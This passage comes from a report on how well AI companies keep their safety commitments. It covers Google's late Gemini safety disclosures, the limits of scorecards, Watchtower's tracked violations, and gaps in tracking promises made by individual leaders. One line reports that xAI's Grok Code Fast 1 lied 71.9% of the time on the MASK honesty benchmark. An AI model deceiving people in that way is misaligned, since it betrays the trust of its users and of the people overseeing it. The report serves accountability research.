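Even on that definition, Google didn't clearly break the promise to assess risks before deployment. It said it had run its own tests first, and the Seoul text requires companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". PauseAI accused Google of breaking only the spirit of that promise. Its stronger charge concerned paragraph VIII and doesn't depend on the release date. For five months Google wouldn't say whether any government had tested the model, even when journalists asked. The words "if at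 all" in paragraph VIII suggest that a company should say so when no government was involved, so Google would have a weak defence if it replied that the paragraph requires only a general account of how outsiders take part, not one for each model.

Doshi's explanation was more useful than either official statement. She described the rule Google was applying, so outsiders could predict when a report would appear and debate whether the rule was reasonable. The August statement was accurate, but many readers would have wrongly concluded from it that the British institute tested the model before its release.

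A scorecard might not register these delays. Under a yes-or-no indicator for publishing safety tests, Google would have had no point for this model on April 1 and a full point on May 1, with nothing deducted for lateness. OpenAI would likewise have lost nothing for publishing the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release. But OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model".

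### Trackers of individual violations

The Midas Project's Watchtower tracker records changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. A February 2026 case resembles the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". Google updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which then scored 84.6% on a test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that Google had run further ones. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report, and The Midas Project suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on that model.

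Watchtower also covers a dispute over a numerical limit. In August 2025 xAI wrote that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

### Promises by individuals

None of these projects measures how often individual employees keep their promises. The Future of Life Institute considers whether a company's leaders acknowledge catastrophic risks in public. Its reviewers also found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their companies' conduct. But the institute doesn't list the leaders' promises and check each one. AI Lab Watch, which rated developers' safety practices, kept a list of companies' commitments but didn't connect the list to its ratings.

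ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* comes closest, since it includes statements by company leaders. But it collects only inconsistencies and broken promises, so it can't show how often leaders keep their word. The OpenAI cases described earlier and the Midas Project's tracker have the same limitation.

Staff statements therefore have no rate comparable to the 53% for the White House commitments, so nobody can use such figures to claim that employees are generally more or less reliable than official documents. To calculate such a rate, researchers would have to choose a group of employees and collect all their public promises from a given year before checking which were kept. They would need to exclude forecasts and reports of fact, and to separate promises about the speaker's own conduct from promises only the company could keep. Even then, they would miss private assurances, such as those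 Habryka says he heard from Anthropic's staff.
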